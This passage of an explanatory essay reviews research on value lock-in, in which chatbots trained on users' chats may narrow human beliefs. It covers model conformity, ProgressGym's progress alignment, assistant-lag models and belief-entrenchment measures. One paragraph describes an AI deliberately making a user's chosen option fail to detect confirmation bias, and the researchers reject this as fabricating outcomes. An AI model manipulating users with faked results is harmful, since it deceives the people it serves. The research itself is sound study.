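That assumption looks doubtful. Among the least active users, Hicke and Tomlinson classified 21.6% of WildChat conversations as creative writing and 14.5% as programming, compared with 3.5% and 5.1% in Copilot. They conclude that WildChat greatly over-represents expert users. Copilot's users may also differ from ChatGPT's, but a site hosted on Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, is unlikely to attract typical users. If WildChat users are unusual, each new GPT version learned mainly from other people, and a narrowing in WildChat would reflect those people's ideas more than its users' own ideas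 returning to them.

King and colleagues found that large US developers appear to train their models on users' chats by default. Hicke and Tomlinson note that researchers have also used WildChat to fine-tune models and build benchmarks, so some of its users' messages have helped train later models, whether or not OpenAI used them.

How much a model learns from such logs is less clear. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) took comments that WildChat users made on unsatisfactory answers and had a strong model write two new answers, one from scratch and one using the comment. A scoring model then compared the two. The answer that used the comment won 44% of the time when the scoring model took the comment into account, but only 9% when it did not. Raw complaints are therefore a noisy guide to better answers. They may also convey users' opinions poorly, although a developer who trains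 on millions of chats could still pick up a faint but consistent lean. The existence of these logs shows that λ₁, the strength of preference learning in the Bayesian model, can be above zero, but not how large it is.

### Variety in newer models

The WildChat data ends in 2024, and models have changed a great deal since. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, up to eight times each. For trees, 95% of answers were "oak". When told simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 20 categories with comparable data on people, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first responses. A person who asks three chatbots the same question may therefore get much the same answer from each, which makes the Bayesian model's assumption of a single shared adviser less artificial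 than it seems.

Parikh measured conformity by how predictable each model's answers were from those of all the others. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist across releases. The GPT series fell from 2.06 bits of surprise to 1.24, which makes the newer model's typical answer nearly 1.8 times as likely among the other models' answers. Claude models also became more conformist until several of the fifth generation moved back toward less common answers, and DeepSeek models showed no consistent trend. When Parikh compared models of similar size, the six families together had no significant trend (p = .42). A new version can also bring more variety. DeepSeek v3.2 was among the most unusual models in the census, although it shares a base model with a much more conventional predecessor.

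The census also gives some evidence about where the uniformity comes from. For three openly documented series of models, Parikh tested the versions saved after each stage of training. Uniformity rose most during supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example answers, usually before any preference learning. In the largest of these models, OLMo 3.1 32B, that stage raised the share of answers that matched the most common one from 23% to 54%. The later stages, including preference learning, raised it only to 57%. Before fine-tuning, the models already ranked the most common answer first in more than half the categories. Since models can become uniform with little influence from users' preferences, growing similarity among them is weak evidence for the feedback loop, and one-word answers about trees reveal little about moral or political views.

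Even a real fall in human variety might not last. In *The Variance Paradox*, Ghafouri (2025) argues that AI first makes ideas more alike and then makes them easier to combine across fields, because specialists in different subjects begin to share a language. In one example, an architect in Seoul could adapt a support system from a design in Berlin because AI tools had given both the same basic style. Ghafouri predicts a U-shaped curve, in which diversity falls at first and novelty rises later.

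Ghafouri offers a theory with testable predictions but does not measure the curve. The theory predicts a recovery only if people select and rework what AI gives them. If they simply accept it, the decline continues. In one year of WildChat, the first half of such a curve would look the same as the beginning of lock-in, because both start with the same loss of diversity.

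## ProgressGym and the proposed remedy, progress alignment

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy for lock-in in June 2024, about a year before *The Lock-in Hypothesis* appeared at a conference. In *ProgressGym*, they argued that developers who train a model on people's present preferences also train it on their present moral errors, which the model may then reinforce across a whole society. They proposed progress alignment, in which developers would align AI systems with the way human values change over time, as when societies abolished slavery, rather than with what people value now.

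Five of ProgressGym's six authors worked at Peking University and one at Cornell. Only Qiu later co-wrote *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, with Zhonghao He, Tejasveer Chugh and Max Kleiman-Weiner, but ProgressGym's acknowledgements credit Zhonghao He for discussions before the project began. The bibliography ML Anthology also lists a 2025 workshop paper by Zhonghao He, Qiu, Kleiman-Weiner and others, including Moshe Glickman, a co-author of the experiment on judging faces.

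After ProgressGym, Qiu sought donations on the funding site Manifund through a proposal titled *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, which raised no money. He called premature lock-in an existential risk in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's sense, which covers the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential as well as extinction. He argued that people are still confused about consciousness and other basic questions in ethics, so freezing their present views could perpetuate great suffering. He estimated that fewer than three people in AI safety worked on the problem full time. He wrote that the longer initiative was not a project of PKU-Alignment, the Peking University team where he had built ProgressGym.

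### Models that stand in for nine centuries

ProgressGym uses language models trained on historical text to stand in for people whose values change. Qiu and colleagues collected 38 GB of text dating from 1221 to 2022 and trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3 on the text from each century, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. This produced 18 models covering nine centuries. The benchmark experiments used only the 8-billion-parameter models.

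To compare values, the researchers asked each model 5,104 questions and condensed the answers into scores on 19 dimensions, such as unwillingness to deceive, loyalty to one's group and religious or scientific worldview. They measured the similarity between two models as the cosine of the angle between their lists of scores, which is 1 when the lists are proportional.

An AI system then moves through history one century at a time. In the first task, PG-Follow, its values must match those of the current century. In PG-Predict, they must resemble those of later centuries it has not yet seen. PG-Coevolve is the closest to the lock-in hypothesis, because the AI also influences a simulated person. In each round, the researchers train the AI on human preferences. Next they train the simulated person on answers from the next century's model, which represents the ordinary course of history, and then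 on the AI's answers. The score depends on how far the simulated person's values have advanced, not the AI's.

### Following values or predicting them

The simpler method, lifelong alignment, repeats ordinary preference learning in every century. Extrapolative alignment predicts what people will prefer in a later century, then trains the AI on that prediction.

Suppose the models of three successive centuries choose between an answer that defends slavery, coded −1, and one that condemns it, coded +1. The extrapolative method fits a curve through the recent choices and extends it. A result of +3 means the condemning answer wins and the training data includes three copies of the comparison. The number of copies cannot exceed five.

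| Choices in three centuries | Lifelong | Straight line, one century ahead | Parabola, two centuries ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, +1 | +1 | +3 | +11 |
| −1, +1, +1 | +1 | +1 | −5 |

The second row shows a serious weakness. People have turned against slavery and still oppose it a century later, but the parabola curves downward after their opposition levels off. It therefore predicts that they will defend slavery again, and the AI trains on five copies of that prediction.

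The paper's equations are inconsistent about which curve each method fits. The table follows a theorem in an appendix, where the "second-order" method fits a parabola. Under the difference equation in the main text, that method would fit a straight line and predict +1 in the second row.

### The results

The researchers tried each method with RLHF and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without the separate scoring model that RLHF uses. A perfect score on PG-Coevolve is 45.

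| Method | With RLHF | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 38.6 | 36.7 |
| Straight line | Failed | 36.5 |
| Parabola | Failed | 39.0 |

The best extrapolative result beats the best lifelong one by about 0.3 points, and the paper gives no margin of error. Within DPO, extrapolating with a parabola gained 2.3 points, while extrapolating with a straight line gained nothing. Both extrapolative runs with RLHF failed because repeated training destroyed the model's ability to follow instructions. Lifelong DPO, which makes no predictions, scored highest on PG-Predict, the task that rewards foresight. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and "far from conclusive". The models were also small and from 2024, so the failures are little evidence of how a much stronger model would perform.

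The experiment lacks the most important comparison, because it includes no run with an AI whose values stay fixed and no run without an AI. A fixed model could have answered the questions in every century, although the researchers say that methods without a time dimension cannot be applied to these tasks. Without such a run, the scores do not show whether AI held back the simulated person's values at all, or how much either method helped.

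It is also unclear whether the experiment contained a full feedback loop. According to the main text, the AI learns from people it has already influenced. In the appendix's pseudocode, however, it learns from the original model of each century, which its answers do not change. If the program followed the pseudocode, the AI influenced the simulated person, but the influenced person did not affect the AI.

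### Whether later values are better

Both PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve reward resemblance to later centuries. For each century, the score takes the highest similarity to that century or any later one, then adds up the results. A model that matched the 21st century perfectly and had zero similarity to the others would earn nine points in a round, while one that matched only the 13th would earn one.

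Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as "strictly value-neutral" because the algorithms learn the direction of progress from history, rather than having it specified in advance. This is a fair defence against the charge that the researchers wrote their own politics into the method, but the approach still relies on the assumption that later beliefs were better than earlier ones. An algorithm that extrapolated from the 16th and 17th centuries, when the Atlantic slave trade was growing, might have predicted wider acceptance of slavery.

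A supporter could reply that aligning a model with today's preferences isn't neutral either, since it favours today's values. In his funding proposal, Qiu argues that a remedy can be imperfect as long as it does better than lock-in. That is reasonable, but a wrong forecast also does harm. If many people use an AI that promotes the values it predicts they will hold, they may come to hold those values because the AI promoted them, and the forecast will appear correct.

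The ProgressGym paper argues that extrapolation avoids locking people in because the AI acts on what their values would have become without it. Developers can estimate this from historical data because it predates chatbots. But once an AI is widely used, the preferences developers collect already reflect its influence, and so does any trend fitted to them.

The historical record is also narrow. About 99.9% of the documents are in English, and one legal collection supplies about two-thirds of the text, judging by the paper's figures for document counts and lengths. The researchers acknowledge the lack of cultural diversity and say changes in the mix of sources could bias the results.

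They also found that the models reflect historical values only weakly. This is unsurprising, because each began as Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text. The researchers also had another modern model, Mistral-7B, clean the historical documents and translate old or foreign passages into modern English. When asked about God and the king, the larger 13th-century model replied that in many monarchies people often consider the king to be appointed by God, which sounds more like a modern description of the belief than a statement by a medieval person who held it.

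On some groups of dimensions, all nine centuries look much alike. The researchers suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable, but the same pattern would appear if the models had failed to absorb the values of their period. This similarity also makes high scores easier to reach, because an AI that resembles one century also resembles the others.

### Assistants that lag behind their users

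A later paper, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), models a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. The model offers a way to compare following values with predicting them. The three researchers work at Google DeepMind and were not involved in ProgressGym.

In their equations, social and economic conditions favour certain values, and people move toward those values at a rate w. Each assistant keeps a running average of its user's values, which it updates at a rate λ, and it pulls the user back toward that average with strength α. If the favoured values change at a steady speed v, a user who has no contact with other people ends up trailing them by:

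(v / w) × (1 + α/λ)

Without an assistant, the gap is v/w. At the paper's default settings, α and λ are equal, so the assistant doubles the gap. If the assistant learned ten times as fast, it would widen the gap by only 10%. This favours lifelong alignment, since an assistant with an up-to-date picture of its user does little harm even if it makes no predictions.

Tomašev and colleagues call the delay "value lock-in", but it is milder than lock-in in the Bayesian model. If conditions change once and then stay the same, the people these equations describe always reach the new values eventually.

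The delay can spread from people to institutions. When social conditions in the model depend partly on what people already value, users whose values change slowly also slow the change in those conditions. The paper calls this "double stagnation". If institutions respond to people as quickly as people respond to conditions, society changes at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. Adding an assistant at the default settings reduces this to a third.

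The paper's other main result, "normative mode collapse", is a loss of differences between groups. Suppose circumstances favour a value of +1 in one community and −1 in another. If people give enough weight to one another's views, both communities end up near 0, which suits neither. Assistants don't contribute to this result, because once values settle, each assistant's record matches its user and the assistant no longer shifts the user's values. In an extension of the model, developers give every assistant the same values, which can draw the communities together even without strong social influence.

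The researchers suggest that an assistant should influence its user less when the user's values no longer fit the conditions, and should update its picture of the user faster. In their simulation, this frees people from outdated values after a sudden change. But it requires information about which values the conditions favour, and the researchers concede that a real system would have only indirect signals of this. They also acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish beneficial from harmful change. If a society were abandoning human rights, an assistant that held its users to their older values might protect those rights.

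### AI that helps people reason

Qiu and colleagues also describe a remedy that doesn't depend on historical trends, in which AI helps with moral philosophy. Extrapolation can only strengthen or weaken answers already on the questionnaire, but they believe new concepts have driven much of moral progress. In his proposal, Qiu adds that an AI could use Socratic questioning to help people examine their own views. People who change their minds this way have a reason for doing so, which they may not have if an AI nudges them to follow a trend. ProgressGym does not test the idea.

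The approach requires models that can revise their beliefs for good reasons. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025, with Qiu as joint first author) introduced a way to measure this. If you could predict that further thought would make you more confident, you should already be more confident now. A rational reasoner's starting view should therefore not predict which way it will move.

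The researchers had GPT-4o rate, from 0 to 1, the belief a model expressed at each stage of its reasoning. They fitted a straight line relating the change in belief to the earlier belief. The slope of that line is the Martingale Score, and a positive score means views tend to harden. At a score of 0.1, a model that starts at 0.8 moves, on average, 0.06 further upward in one step than a model that starts at 0.2.

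They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, each with three instructions, on three kinds of question. When models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts of real events, 0.086 for decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper, and 0.103 for opinions from r/ChangeMyView. Entrenchment was therefore strongest on value-laden questions, the kind a moral adviser would have to handle.

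Instructions made little difference to the average score, which was 0.072 when the researchers told models to think critically, 0.075 without special instructions, and 0.082 when they told models to favour their first view. Debate between two copies of a model looked more promising for forecasts, where none of the 18 combinations had a score significantly different from zero. But many combinations showed clear entrenchment in debates about conference papers.

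In forecasting, combinations with higher scores were less accurate. With step-by-step reasoning, a score of 0 went with forecasts slightly better than guessing, and a score of 0.04 with forecasts worse than guessing. These results count against a harmless explanation for positive scores, which is that good reasoning can correct a model that starts out too cautious. Such a model might give 60% to events that happen 80% of the time, then move closer to 80%. Its starting view would predict the direction of change, even though its beliefs improved. The researchers found no link between score and accuracy for conference papers, and opinions from r/ChangeMyView have no agreed right answers to check against.

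He and colleagues suggest using the score as a training objective to teach models not to grow more confident in their views without evidence. This training could make an AI a better adviser, though a model that reasons well can still learn false beliefs from its users. The study measures how a model reasons without new outside evidence.

### Biased choices and repeated evidence

Both forms of progress alignment take people's choices as evidence of their values. Biechy, Li and colleagues, including Qiu and He, question this inference in *From Observation to Intervention* (2026). They model a user who repeatedly picks from several options and learns from whether each pick succeeds, while an AI sees only the picks.

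Suppose the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that works 40% of the time then seems to work 70% of the time. An unbiased user whose option really works 70% of the time would behave exactly the same way, so an observer could not tell the two users apart, however long they watched.

That proof covers a user who makes the same kind of mistake at a constant rate. With confirmation bias, the rate changes, because a more confident person dismisses more failures. The researchers prove that such a user can stay with an inferior option forever. After 1,000 rounds of one simulation, the biased user had fallen short of always choosing the best option by 17 times as much as an unbiased user. An AI that learned from those choices would record the inferior option as what the user wants. It is still unknown whether an AI could detect this kind of bias just by watching the user.

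An AI could detect confirmation bias by making the user's favourite option fail repeatedly and checking whether the user keeps choosing it. In the simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to distinguish biased users from unbiased ones with high reliability. Biechy and colleagues say that this would be far too disruptive in practice and that AI systems should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend low-stakes tests with consenting users and counter-evidence that people can verify. Detecting a bias also doesn't correct it, and someone who holds on to a belief despite contrary evidence may be right.

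Another group, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), has tried to stop the double counting that drives lock-in in the Bayesian model. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, they trained two small language models to use information about where each report came from. The model should not become more confident each time a report repeats the same observation, and its response to new evidence should not depend on how often people have repeated the old evidence.

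Compared with training on the task alone, the method reduced unwarranted changes in confidence after eight repetitions by 89–91% and errors in responding to new evidence by 41–44%. The improvement also carried over to a simulated feedback loop where the more confident the model was, the more repeated reports it received in later rounds.

The method works only if someone identifies the origin of each report. Chat logs rarely contain that information, because users seldom mention that they are repeating an idea from an earlier chatbot answer. Developers would have to trace users' ideas to their sources or estimate how many came from AI. But they would not need to change users' habits, because in the Bayesian model, reducing the AI's trust in its users enough prevents lock-in by itself.
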